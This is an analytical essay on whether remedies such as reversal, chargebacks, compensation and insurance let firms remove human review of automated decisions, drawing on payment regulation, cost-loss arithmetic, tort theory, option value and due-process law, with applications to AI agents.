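# Reversibility, chargebacks and insurance as preconditions for removing human review

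## What it means to undo, compensate or pool an automated error

Human review means that a person checks a decision before it takes effect. Many industries do without it for most of what they process. Card networks approve payments, exchanges match trades, and insurers' software pays or denies claims without anyone looking at the individual case. One explanation for why this has worked is that the errors can be repaired. A wrong charge comes off the bill, an exchange cancels a trade at an absurd price, an insurer pays a claim on appeal, and a broadcaster gives free airtime to an advertiser whose campaign reached too few people. If this explanation is right, such remedies are a precondition for removing human review, and an industry that lacks them should hesitate before copying one that has them. Companies now face the same choice with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take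 actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. They have to decide which of those actions a person should approve first.

### One wrong charge, repaired three ways

A shop's billing program charges a customer's credit card $100 twice for a single order. No person sees the second charge go through. The customer spots it on the monthly statement and complains.

The simplest repair is reversal, which puts things back as they were. The shop or the bank cancels the second charge and any interest on it, and the balance returns to what it should have been. Reversal works well here because a returned $100 is as good as the original. Most things are not interchangeable in this way. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents by how far anyone can undo them, and they set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the prior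 state in full. Whoever acted must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Even the double charge can fail the last condition. If the extra $100 pushed the card over its limit and a hotel turned the customer away that night, a refund would not undo the lost night. The error could then only be compensated, which means paying or otherwise making up for effects that persist, perhaps with a voucher and an apology. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if some known further step reaches a state that whoever took the action accepts as equivalent, at a cost that is bounded and knowable beforehand. A refund button alone does not show that a charge meets these conditions.

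Database researchers encountered the same distinction decades ago. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, describe transactions that a system commits "erroneously" because they pass its own checks and the reason to regret them emerges only later, outside the system. That is a fair description of most automated errors. Standard databases treat a committed transaction as permanent. They also avoid undoing a transaction once others have read its results, since they would have to abort those too, which can set off further aborts. Korth and colleagues instead propose a compensating transaction, which undoes the effects "in a semantic manner" and leaves the later work in place. In their example, a customer returns goods and the store can give a refund or store credit. But the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier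 and put the customer on a mailing list, and store policy has to settle what happens to both. The store's records end up consistent, though they may differ from what they would have been without the sale.

If the second charge came instead from a thief who has vanished with the goods, reversing it would need the thief's cooperation. The bank or the shop repays the customer anyway and covers such losses out of the fees it collects on everyone's payments. This is pooling, which means spreading losses over many parties through insurance, fees or a shared fund. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, do this formally through default funds. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a standard-setting body of central banks, defines a default fund as money that participants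 pay in beforehand to absorb the losses that remain when one of them defaults and its own resources run out. Pooling works best when losses arrive separately, and it works poorly for correlated errors, which affect many users at once because they share a cause such as the same model.

Recourse means any arrangement that repairs an automated error after it happens, by reversal, compensation or pooling. One procedure can do more than one of these. A chargeback, in which the card network returns a payment to the buyer after a dispute, is a reversal when the shop gives back money it had no right to, and closer to pooling when a bank pays out of its fee income.

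### The point of no return

Finality is the point after which no party or operator can reverse a transaction under the system's own rules. Someone who has received a final payment can spend it without worrying that it will be reversed. Payment specialists use a related term, final settlement, which the CPMI glossary defines as an "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer or discharge of an obligation and describes as a legally defined moment. Regulators generally want that moment to come early. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) adopt the same definition and call for final settlement no later than the day a payment is due, because waiting overnight leaves participants exposed to one another.

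The drawback is that the payer cannot reverse the transfer. Compensation is still possible, since the recipient can send a new payment back or a third party can cover the loss while the original transfer stands. So a payment system can make transfers final and still give the payer recourse.

Recourse also needs an end point. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a federal regulation that covers credit card disputes, bars a bank that has credited a customer from taking the money back after the deadline for resolving the dispute, even if evidence later shows there was no error. It makes one sensible exception, for double refunds. If the bank credits $100 and the shop later refunds the same $100, the bank may withdraw its credit once the shop's has posted, provided the customer ends up with at least the amount of the error and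 no extra fees.

### What any remedy needs

Somebody has to notice the error in time. The card rules give the customer 60 days from the date the bank sent the first statement showing the charge. If the bank did not send that statement on time, the 60 days start on the date it was due, and the customer gets another 60 days once it arrives. An automated error that appears on no statement, or affects somebody who receives none, may therefore have a remedy that nobody uses.

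Somebody also needs the authority to act, and here it is the bank. By law, it must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two complete billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Meanwhile the customer may withhold the disputed amount, and the bank may not report the customer as delinquent for doing so. A customer who complains that goods never arrived does not have to approach the shop first. These protections are much stronger than a right to ask the party that made the mistake to reconsider.

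Records have to show what happened, because the bank must investigate reasonably before rejecting a complaint. For an unauthorized charge, the commentary lists methods such as comparing the purchase with the customer's usual pattern, checking where the goods went, and comparing signatures. The bank may not automatically reject a claim because the customer declined to sign an affidavit. It may instead pay the claim without investigating, which will often be cheaper for small sums.

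An investigation of this kind is later review, a check that a person makes after the decision has taken effect. A system that no longer has people review decisions beforehand therefore still involves people, but they check only the few cases that somebody disputes. Most of the saving comes from not checking the rest.

Finally, a solvent party has to bear the loss. A right to a refund from a bankrupt shop is worth little unless someone else will pay the refund, and in card payments the shop's own bank does. An AI agent has no money of its own, so who will pay for its errors has to be decided before anything goes wrong.

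*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with little supervision, proposes much the same measures: an identifier for each action so that people can find it, a statement of who reviews a challenge, retained evidence, available remedies and enough time to use them. The process must also be open to people who never used the agent, so a customer should not need access to an employee's console to get a record corrected. The paper also recommends judging an undo by its consequences, since restoring a file does not recall a software release that has already gone out.

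### When review pays

Whether to put a person in front of a decision is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one case, *p* the chance that the case contains an error, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. Without review, the expected loss per case is *p* × *L*. With review it is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because the firm pays the reviewer every time and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper course when

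*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because a wrong amount and a wrong description cost different sums. If the reviewer is perfect, *d* equals 1 and the condition becomes *p* > *c*/*L*. This is the cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability forecasts, traces to work by Murphy in 1977. In that paper's example, when the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worth buying if it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 40%.

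If the firm recovers a share *r* of the loss *L* from an uncaught error and spends *k* on the dispute, the error costs it (1 − *r*) × *L* + *k*. An illustrative case has an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, a review cost of $2, and recourse that returns 90% of the loss at $25 a dispute.

| Payment | Recourse | Loss per uncaught error | Expected saving from review | Worth $2? |
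|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | None | $100 | $0.08 | No |
| $100 | 90% back, $25 dispute | $35 | $0.03 | No |
| $5,000 | None | $5,000 | $4.00 | Yes |
| $5,000 | 90% back, $25 dispute | $525 | $0.42 | No |

Among a thousand payments of $5,000, suppose one on average is wrong. Without recourse, letting them all through costs an expected $5,000. Checking them all costs $2,000 and still leaves an expected $1,000 of missed error, for a total of $3,000. With recourse, letting them all through costs $525, less than the cost of review alone, because the firm pays for a dispute only on the bad payments rather than for review on every payment.

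Reviewing the $100 payment isn't worthwhile with or without recourse. On these figures, review becomes worthwhile at $2,500 without recourse and at $24,750 with it, so recourse changes the decision only for payments between those amounts. Many card payments are for far less than $2,500, which weakens the claim that chargebacks are why human review disappeared from card payments.

The result is also sensitive to *r*, which depends on all the conditions above. Recourse has to recover a little over half the loss to make review of the $5,000 payment unnecessary. If it returns 90% of the loss from each reported error but customers report only half of the errors, the effective share falls to 45%. The expected saving from review then rises back to $2.22, and the reviewer is worth paying for again.

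The other quantities are also uncertain. A fixed *d* of 0.8 is a simplification. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites studies in which detection varies with how common errors are, the reviewer's workload and incentives, and the information that comes with each case. A reviewer who passes 999 good payments for each bad one may well catch fewer than 80% of the bad ones. The cost *c* also varies, because the rest of the queue waits while a reviewer checks one item. The model in *Queue & AI* (2026) counts that delay as part of the cost of review, so a busy office rationally checks less. Lonkar lists queueing delay, correlated errors and mistakes introduced by reviewers among the complications that the simple rule omits.

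*p* does not have to be the same for every case either. If a system can tell which of its outputs are doubtful, a firm can send only those to a person. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows formally that scarce reviewers are best used on the cases with the largest expected saving. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much this reduces checking on six document-heavy financial tasks, using four AI models. When the tools gave no indication of confidence, a person had to check everything. Requiring the tools to cite sources and state their confidence cut that share to 49%, and the errors that slipped through stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. That is a useful saving, but people still had to read about half the output, even though the tools were already about 95% accurate on these tasks.

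### Whose loss goes into the sum

The rule's result depends on whose losses are counted, because compensation moves a loss without erasing it. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card to buy $5,000 of goods. The bank repays the customer and recovers $4,500 from the shop. The bank loses $525, including the cost of the dispute, so by its own calculation a check on the payment would have been worth $0.42, and it reasonably declines to spend $2 on one. The shop loses $4,500. Their combined loss is $5,025, which makes the check worth $4.02 to the two of them, about twice what the bank saved by skipping it.

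Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.13*, a bank may not charge a customer for any part of resolving an error that did occur, so the customer has little to lose beyond the time it takes to write in. Customers therefore have little reason to demand human review of card payments.

When a shop refunds a double charge, it returns money it had no right to, so the only loss is the cost of the dispute. At $25 a dispute, a check would have saved all parties combined two cents. Reversal can therefore justify dropping human review from every party's point of view. With compensation and pooling, whether dropping it is justified depends on who makes the decision and whether the people who end up paying had any say in it.

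## The case that recourse let firms drop human review

The cost rule shows that recourse can make human review a poor use of money. The thesis is a historical claim that firms stopped reviewing individual decisions because someone could repair the wrong ones. The strongest argument for it is as follows.

1. Every automated system gets some decisions wrong, and nobody can tell beforehand exactly which ones.
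2. Having a person check every decision costs more than it saves, unless an uncaught error is expensive.
3. Recourse makes an uncaught error cheaper. It also makes people willing to live with decisions that nobody checked, because they expect someone to put a wrong one right.
4. So recourse makes it affordable and tolerable to drop human review of decisions that would otherwise need it.
5. Automation without human review therefore became standard in industries that had recourse, and stayed partial in industries that lacked it.

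The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third combines a claim about the firm's costs with a claim about everyone else's consent, and one can be true without the other. The fifth does not follow from the fourth alone, because an industry could have dropped review for some other reason and acquired its remedies later.

### From every case to the disputed ones

Solving the cost rule for the loss *L*, with the same symbols as before, gives the size of error above which review pays:

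*L* > (*c* / (*p* × *d*) − *k*) / (1 − *r*).

Without recourse, *r* and *k* are zero and the threshold is *c* / (*p* × *d*). With the earlier figures, that is $2,500, compared with $24,750 when there is recourse. Step 4 of the argument is about decisions between those two amounts.

Recourse also shifts the remaining staff from reviewing every payment to handling disputes. Suppose a firm handles a million payments a year at those rates. Reviewing them all at $2 each costs $2 million. About 1,000 are wrong. If customers dispute all of those, plus four valid payments for each wrong one, the firm handles 5,000 disputes at $25 each and spends $125,000. Its staff now look at one payment in 200 and take far longer on each. They also have better information, such as a customer's complaint that a parcel never came, which no reviewer could have known when the payment went through.

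The formula complicates the thesis, though, because better software can raise the threshold as much as recourse can. If a firm with no recourse cuts its software's error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the threshold rises to $25,000, almost exactly where 90% recourse put it. So if a firm lets $10,000 decisions through unchecked, we cannot tell from that alone whether good remedies or good software made it possible.

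### Acting first and paying afterwards

Accident law has long included the idea of allowing an activity that is certain to do harm and paying for the harm later. In *The Decision for Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi observed that virtually all societies permit many activities that are sure to cause accidents, because they value the activities enough to accept the accidents. He set out a framework in which the market price of a risky activity includes the cost of its accidents. Card fees that cover fraud work in roughly this way.

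Calabresi had already written about spreading such costs in a 1961 article. Geistfeld (2014), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, returns to that article's warning that "risk distribution" is ambiguous, and explains that it can refer to the way liability directs scarce resources, the spreading of losses across society, or a fair final distribution. An arrangement that does well in one sense can do badly in another. A flat fee on every payment spreads losses very well but gives nobody much reason to prevent them, since careful and careless shops pay the same. *Assessing the Insurance Role of Tort Liability After Calabresi* lists correlated risks and catastrophic losses among the things that interfere with liability as a form of insurance, and an error in software that thousands of firms share could produce both.

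Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, give the argument its legal form. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take something must first buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it without asking if they then pay a value that a court or other public body sets. Most accident law uses liability rules because, if people had a property right against accidental injury, every driver would have to negotiate beforehand with everyone the car might hit. Calabresi and Melamed point out that this would be so expensive that it would prevent many worthwhile activities.

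Steps 2 and 3 apply the same argument to automated decisions: asking first is expensive, so the firm acts and pays for its mistakes. The parallel is imperfect, because the person who reviews a decision usually works for the firm and does not speak for the customer. Human review is therefore a much weaker protection than a property rule, and the customer may lose less by giving it up than the comparison suggests. In *A Broader View of the Cathedral*, Calabresi calls it an error to see liability rules as "second best" to consent.

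Liability rules need somebody to put a price on the harm. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a landowner who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may love the place, but a public valuation will ignore the difference. Some harms have no acceptable objective measure, and they argue that the state must then either ignore the harm or forbid the transaction that causes it. If the thesis is right, automation should be slowest where errors do this kind of harm, such as wrongful accusations of fraud, which have no obvious price, unlike wrong charges.

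### What it is worth to be able to change course

The economics of conservation explains why reversal has a value that compensation lacks. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can, in important cases, lower the net benefit of going ahead and justify some restriction.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. An owner can develop a piece of land now or leave it. Development is permanent, and by the next period the owner will know how valuable the land is in each state. Let *B*(0) be the later benefit if the land is undeveloped and *B*(1) the benefit if it is developed, both unknown today. Leaving the land alone today has an extra value of

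E[max{*B*(0), *B*(1)}] − max{E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]},

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect by waiting, learning the facts and then choosing the better use. The second is what the owner can expect by choosing the better use on today's averages. The difference is never negative. It can only help to choose after learning.

The same calculation applies to an automated decision. Suppose a wholesaler's software has to accept or hold an order that has a 90% chance of earning $40 and a 10% chance of losing $600. The wholesaler will find out within a week whether the order is good.

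| What the wholesaler can do | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Accept, with no way back | −$24 |
| Refuse | $0 |
| Hold for a week, then decide | $36, if the customer waits |
| Accept now, cancel a bad order for $10 | $35 |

The software should hold an order it can't cancel later, but if cancelling costs little, it can accept the order immediately and keep nearly all of the value of waiting. This is the best theoretical support for the thesis that recourse let firms drop human review, since the right to cancel reduces the need for caution. The argument depends on cancellation costing little and on the relevant facts arriving before the goods are gone.

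The theory does not rule out automating irreversible actions. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the 1974 paper's point that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. If the chance of a bad order were 1%, accepting an order that can't be reversed would be worth $33.60, and a wholesaler whose customers won't wait should accept.

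### Disputes as error labels

Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish learning that happens whether or not anyone acts from learning that requires acting. Biologists can study the plants on a site without anyone developing it, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. They thought the first kind was often more relevant to environmental decisions, and they agreed that the second strengthens the case for at least some action.

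Automated decisions are often like drilling, in that a firm has to act to get information. A firm that holds back every doubtful order never learns which ones were good. Letting some through reveals the errors, and recourse limits the resulting losses. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right policy depends on how much action it takes to get the information. If a small trial reveals most of the errors, a firm has no reason to begin with all its customers.

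Firms learn of many errors through disputes. An upheld dispute identifies a wrong decision, which gives engineers the kind of labelled example they need to correct or retrain a system. So proponents can argue that recourse makes errors bearable and may also make them rarer over time.

Medicine offers some evidence that claims can be used in this way. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims data and turned them into best practices. They credit it with helping to sharply reduce deaths while insurance became more widely available. However, it was doctors who learned from those claims, which does not show that software improves in the same way.

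Labels from disputes are also biased, because they come only from errors that somebody noticed and reported. A customer whose genuine payment was declined has no charge to dispute, so a system that learns only from disputes gets data on its wrong approvals but not its wrong refusals, and will tend to become too strict. Disputes are slow, so a fault can keep producing the same error until complaints arrive.

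The firm must also gain something by using the labels. Calabresi and Melamed argue that accident costs should go to whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For an automated decision, that will often be the firm running the software. The bank in the stolen-card example passed most of the loss to the shop, so it had little reason to improve anything.

However, putting the cost on the right party creates a problem for step 3. Suppose customers have always borne the loss from wrong $5,000 transfers, so the bank has no financial reason to spend $2 on a check. A new law then makes the bank refund its customers in full. At the earlier error and catch rates, a check now saves the bank $4, and it should start reviewing transfers that it used to let through. Customers may be happier with automation, but recourse has given the bank a reason to bring back human review.

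### The same argument for AI agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the most direct case for relying on recourse with AI agents in *GOEX*. They start from the practice of having a person approve a language model's proposed code or action before it runs. Code is notoriously hard to understand, and they argue that judging its result is often much easier. They would let the action run, have a person judge the result, and provide a way to undo the action. In the cost rule's terms, this later review is cheaper and more likely to catch the error.

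These advocates of acting first do not rely on undo for everything. An email can no longer be recalled after a while, so they would limit the possible damage instead, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. How strict the limits should be depends on what the user can tolerate. Someone might accept a pizza going to the wrong address but still keep the agent away from their bank account. Such limits prevent harm rather than reverse it, so even they expect recourse to be only part of the protection. They also warn that if an error is reported late, the system may already have built further work on it.

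In *Remediation*, Vanlightly makes a related case for planning recovery before an agent acts, with measures such as backups and logs. He doubts that an agent should be trusted to repair its own mistakes, because the misunderstanding that caused the damage may also spoil the repair.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. This test is the cost rule with an insurance premium added. They consider human review reasonable for high-risk actions but think it weakens the economic case for agents when it becomes the default. They would involve a person only when the expected loss avoided is worth the cost.

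Trout and colleagues make the broader claim that insurance enabled maritime trade, commercial nuclear power and other developments by limiting losses and spreading good practice. They cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. The survey is consistent with the thesis, but it does not show that better remedies would have led any firm to adopt AI faster. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and several co-authors work for insurers, so their employers stand to benefit from the conclusion that the world needs more AI insurance. Trout and colleagues also report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, while most of insurers' exposure to AI agents was unpriced and fell under policies written for other risks. Firms did not wait for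 explicit cover, but some may have had cover without knowing it, so the growth in spending is weaker evidence against the thesis than it first appears.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that firms remove human review only when they have recourse, meaning that someone can reverse errors, compensate for them or pool the losses. The weak claim is that recourse is one of the factors that widen the range of decisions firms can automate.

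The strong claim, that firms drop human review only when they have recourse, fails for small payments, which are not worth checking even without recourse. It has to be limited to decisions whose errors are costly enough that a firm without recourse would want a person to look. If the limited claim is true, remedies should appear before firms remove reviewers, and reviewers should return if the remedies are taken away. One well-documented industry that made large, error-prone decisions for years without human review or recourse would refute it. The obvious places to look are blockchain payments, which are final by design, and bank transfers, which for a long time carried no general right to a refund.

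The weak claim is harder to refute because it allows for automation without recourse. If it is right, firms should raise the sum below which they let decisions through unchecked when a remedy improves and the error rate stays the same. Within a single firm, people should also review irreversible actions more often than reversible ones of the same value and error rate. The weak claim would be wrong too if better remedies repeatedly left the amount of review unchanged, or if review depended only on the size and frequency of errors.

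Comparing industries will not settle whether recourse let firms drop human review, because good remedies may be a result of reliable automation rather than its cause. A shop whose software rarely makes mistakes can afford a generous refund policy. The most useful cases are those in which a law or a network rule changed the remedy while the software stayed much the same. Even then, the expected effect depends on who pays. The weak claim predicts less human review if the money comes from a shared fund or another firm, while the cost rule predicts more if it comes from the firm that made the decision.

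## The rival accounts: low stakes, prevention and the right to a human decision

Firms may have stopped reviewing individual decisions for reasons that have little to do with recourse. Most of the decisions may have been too small or too quick for anyone to check, or firms may have become better at preventing errors and so had less need to undo them. Some lawyers object more fundamentally that certain decisions need a person involved before they take effect, however good the remedies are. These accounts lead to different predictions about when remedies appear, how automation fares without them and who uses them.

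### Too small, too fast and easy to count

The low-stakes account starts from the $100 payment in the cost rule, where a $2 check saves only $0.08 even without recourse. With the same reviewer, the software would have to get 2.5% of these payments wrong before the check saved $2. If most automated decisions are like this one, firms never had a good reason to employ reviewers, and refund rights came later, perhaps because customers complained.

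Other decisions are larger but leave no time for review. Suppose a trading program finds a price that will last for a twentieth of a second. Nobody can read the order in that time, so the firm either lets the program trade or doesn't trade. If 999 trades in 1,000 make $2 and the other loses $1,000, the firm gains about $1 per trade on average, and it should let the program trade even if it can't cancel the bad one.

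This works less well when the rare losses are very large. If the bad trade loses $5,000, the average trade loses about $3, and the firm should switch the program off unless it can get most of the money back. With 90% recovery, the average trade gains about $1.50. Nobody checks the trade because of its speed, but the firm may still need recourse before it will trade at all.

Small errors are also frequent enough for a firm to predict their number. A firm that makes a million $100 payments with a 0.1% error rate should expect about 1,000 wrong ones, and if the errors are independent, the number will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. The firm can budget $100,000 for them, or ten cents a payment. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq similarly describes machine decisions as feasible where volume is high and there is enough historical data for good predictions,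 and he doesn't include remedies among these conditions.

A supporter of the recourse thesis could reply that the ten cents is itself recourse, because everyone pays a little to cover errors that affect a few. That is true if the firm uses the money to refund the customers it has wronged. If it refunds nobody, customers are just absorbing small losses. The budget also fails for correlated errors. If a faulty update charges everyone twice, it produces a million errors instead of 1,000, and ten cents a payment raises only $100,000 towards losses of $100 million.

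The bigger difficulty is that a decision can be low-stakes for the organisation and serious for the person it affects. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) attributes American government agencies' adoption of automated decisions to budget shortfalls in the 1990s, cheaper and better computers, and the arrival of the internet. Florida cut the workforce of its department for children and families by 43% after automating public benefits, and Texas expected its system to let it cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years. A wrong refusal of food stamps does an agency very little harm. The low-stakes account can therefore explain why agencies automated decisions that mattered a great deal to the people concerned, but it doesn't show that the agencies were right to automate them.

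If low stakes explained why human review is removed, automation would begin with small, frequent decisions and move on to larger ones as software improved, and remedies would usually arrive later. Where nobody could undo an error, small decisions would still go unreviewed and large ones would keep their reviewers. Few people would use the remedies, because hardly anyone will spend an hour recovering $3. Heavy use of remedies for large sums would be evidence against this explanation.

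### Prevention, and the case for finality

A firm can also manage without reviewers by stopping errors before they happen. It can cap the size of a payment, test its software on past cases, or write rules that reject anything irregular. Under the cost rule described earlier, a large enough fall in the error rate can remove the need for review as effectively as good recourse.

Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, goes further and opens the *Bitcoin White Paper* (2008) by arguing that the ability to undo payments is itself a burden. Online commerce relies on banks and similar institutions as trusted third parties. Because they "cannot avoid mediating disputes", payments through them can never be completely irreversible. Mediation raises transaction costs, which sets a minimum practical payment size and rules out small casual payments. Nakamoto adds a "broader cost", the loss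 of "non-reversible payments for non-reversible services". For example, a customer who reverses the payment for a haircut gets it for free, because the barber can't take it back.

For the firm in the earlier illustration, with 5,000 disputes at $25 each among a million payments, mediation costs an average of 12.5 cents per payment. That is negligible on a $100 purchase but a quarter of the price of a 50-cent one.

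Nakamoto proposes payments that would be computationally impractical to reverse, which would protect sellers from fraud. Buyers could protect themselves with escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive.

The cost is real, but banks can handle small disputes more cheaply than by investigating each one. If a bank paid all 5,000 disputes over 50-cent payments, as the American card rules allow, it would spend $2,500, or a quarter of a cent per payment, though the total could rise once people noticed that it paid every claim. A network could also refuse disputes below a certain sum. Escrow brings back some of the mediation, since somebody has to decide whether the goods arrived. Its advantage over a chargeback system is that only the buyers and sellers who want the protection need to pay for it.

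A more serious problem for prevention is that fixed rules catch only errors that are visible when the rules run. Software can verify a payment's digital signature, but it can't tell from the signature that a fraudster talked the payer into signing. Korth and colleagues devised compensating transactions for such cases.

Prevention also causes errors. Suppose a new rule blocks half of wrong payments and one in 200 good ones. If 1,000 of a million payments are wrong, the rule stops 500 wrong payments and about 5,000 good ones. Whether that's an improvement depends on how much a blocked payment harms the customer, which the firm may never find out.

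If prevention is what allowed firms to drop human review, then automation should expand when testing and limits improve, whether or not remedies change. A new right to reverse payments should make firms more cautious, so that they charge higher fees and ask customers more questions. Systems that cannot reverse transactions should work well even for large sums, and some users, especially sellers, should prefer them. Most people who use remedies should be buyers, some of them dishonest, while sellers and other customers pay for those remedies. Blockchains are the most direct test of these predictions.

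### Decisions that need a person first

Lawyers object that paying people later doesn't repair some errors. Citron describes a federal system for tracing parents who owe child support that misidentified some people. Some of them received no notice before the authorities garnished their wages and damaged their credit. Welfare errors raise the same problem, because a family can't use a back payment in June to buy food in March.

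American law recognised this before agencies used much software. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare benefits, and courts have applied the same requirement to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Recipients can present evidence and question witnesses in front of an impartial official. This hearing is a form of human review, but only for recipients who request it.

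Citron argues that automation left the hearings in place but took away much of their value. Notices often gave little explanation of a decision, and some systems ended benefits without warning. Hearing officers also tend to trust computers too much, which researchers call automation bias.

Colorado's benefits system, launched in 2004, is her main example. Programmers altered more than 900 rules while translating them into code, and the system made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, when the national rate was 5.5%. She imagines a 60-year-old woman who has lost her apartment, stayed with her sister for two weeks and then moved onto the streets. A caseworker types in the details, the software does not class her as homeless, and the caseworker accepts the result. The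 caseworker's involvement doesn't help the woman, who can't tell whether the caseworker described her stay wrongly or a programmer got the rule wrong.

Colorado is awkward for the prevention account as well. The fixed rules that should have prevented errors were causing them.

Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), similar to the cost rule, to decide how much procedure people should get. They weigh what the person stands to lose, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, against what the safeguard would cost. Citron points out that the test goes wrong for software if a court looks at one case at a time. Suppose a faulty rule costs each of 1,000 people $500, and an expert would charge $20,000 to examine the code for one of them. No court would order that to protect $500. But correcting the rule for one person corrects it for everyone, which would save $500,000,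 so even a 5% chance of finding the fault would justify the fee. The test works badly because the errors are correlated, and this time the correlation makes a thorough investigation more worthwhile.

European law contains a more general right. Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes wide exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, people can generally ask for human intervention afterwards and contest the result.

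How much protection this gives depends on what the person in the process actually does. Under official guidance, a decision falls outside the ban if somebody reviews the output and considers other factors before making the final decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a later review. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would check and sign each draft. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. If those five minutes include the referee's check, the referee could read the draft but would hardly have time to go back to the transcript.

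The exception for consent is another weak point, because a company can ask every customer to tick a box. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues on principle that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if some calculation suggests that they would be "better off". Calabresi and Melamed would call such a right inalienable, meaning that its holder can't sell it and nobody else can take it and pay afterwards. This is the position furthest from the recourse thesis. Governments have moved some way towards it. According to *The right to human decision* (2026), political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population, including China, the EU and the United States, have endorsed some version of a right to a human decision. Many of these endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which need not be binding.

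### Huq's reply

Huq thinks that a human decision is often the wrong thing to ask for. He confines his argument to state decisions about individuals, such as those on welfare and bail. He asks whether a right to a human decision would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and offer reasons, make the state treat them as individuals, or limit the power of those who run the machines. He concludes that none of these provides a general justification for the right.

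His argument about accuracy matters most to the recourse thesis. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes. The human choices that replaced it had a far lower success rate. He also cites studies in which probation officers made a risk-scoring tool's predictions less accurate by overriding them.

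The cost rule left out the possibility that reviewers introduce errors, and adding it makes his point more precise. Keep *p* and *d* from that rule, and let *w* be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*w* < *p* × *d* / (1 − *p*).

On the earlier figures, review does more harm than good once the reviewer wrongly overturns more than about one correct decision in 1,250. With an error rate as high as Colorado's 7.4%, the reviewer could wrongly overturn up to one in 16 and still help. This treats a wrong refusal and a wrong approval as equally bad, which many people would dispute. Still, it suggests that human review helps most when the software is poor, and Huq would say that the state should fix the software.

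His hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only because one official looked into it. He finds the story troubling but doubts that a right of appeal is the answer. Wealth, education and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and officials can't easily separate honest appeals from dishonest ones. Correcting cases one at a time may also delay repairs to the system that produces the errors. He instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning that people could insist on a system that meets proper standards of accuracy, due process, privacy and equality. This is the prevention account applied to government, and it counts against individual recourse as well as human review.

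His evidence applies better to some decisions than others. In the probation studies, reviewers second-guess a statistical prediction about someone's future conduct. Taylor's problem was a mistake about her present circumstances, which she had the information to correct, so studies of reoffending are weak evidence of how well officials would handle that kind of appeal. He also relies on the growth in differences between judges' sentences after the Supreme Court loosened the federal sentencing guidelines in 2005. This shows that judges were inconsistent, but not necessarily that they were wrong.

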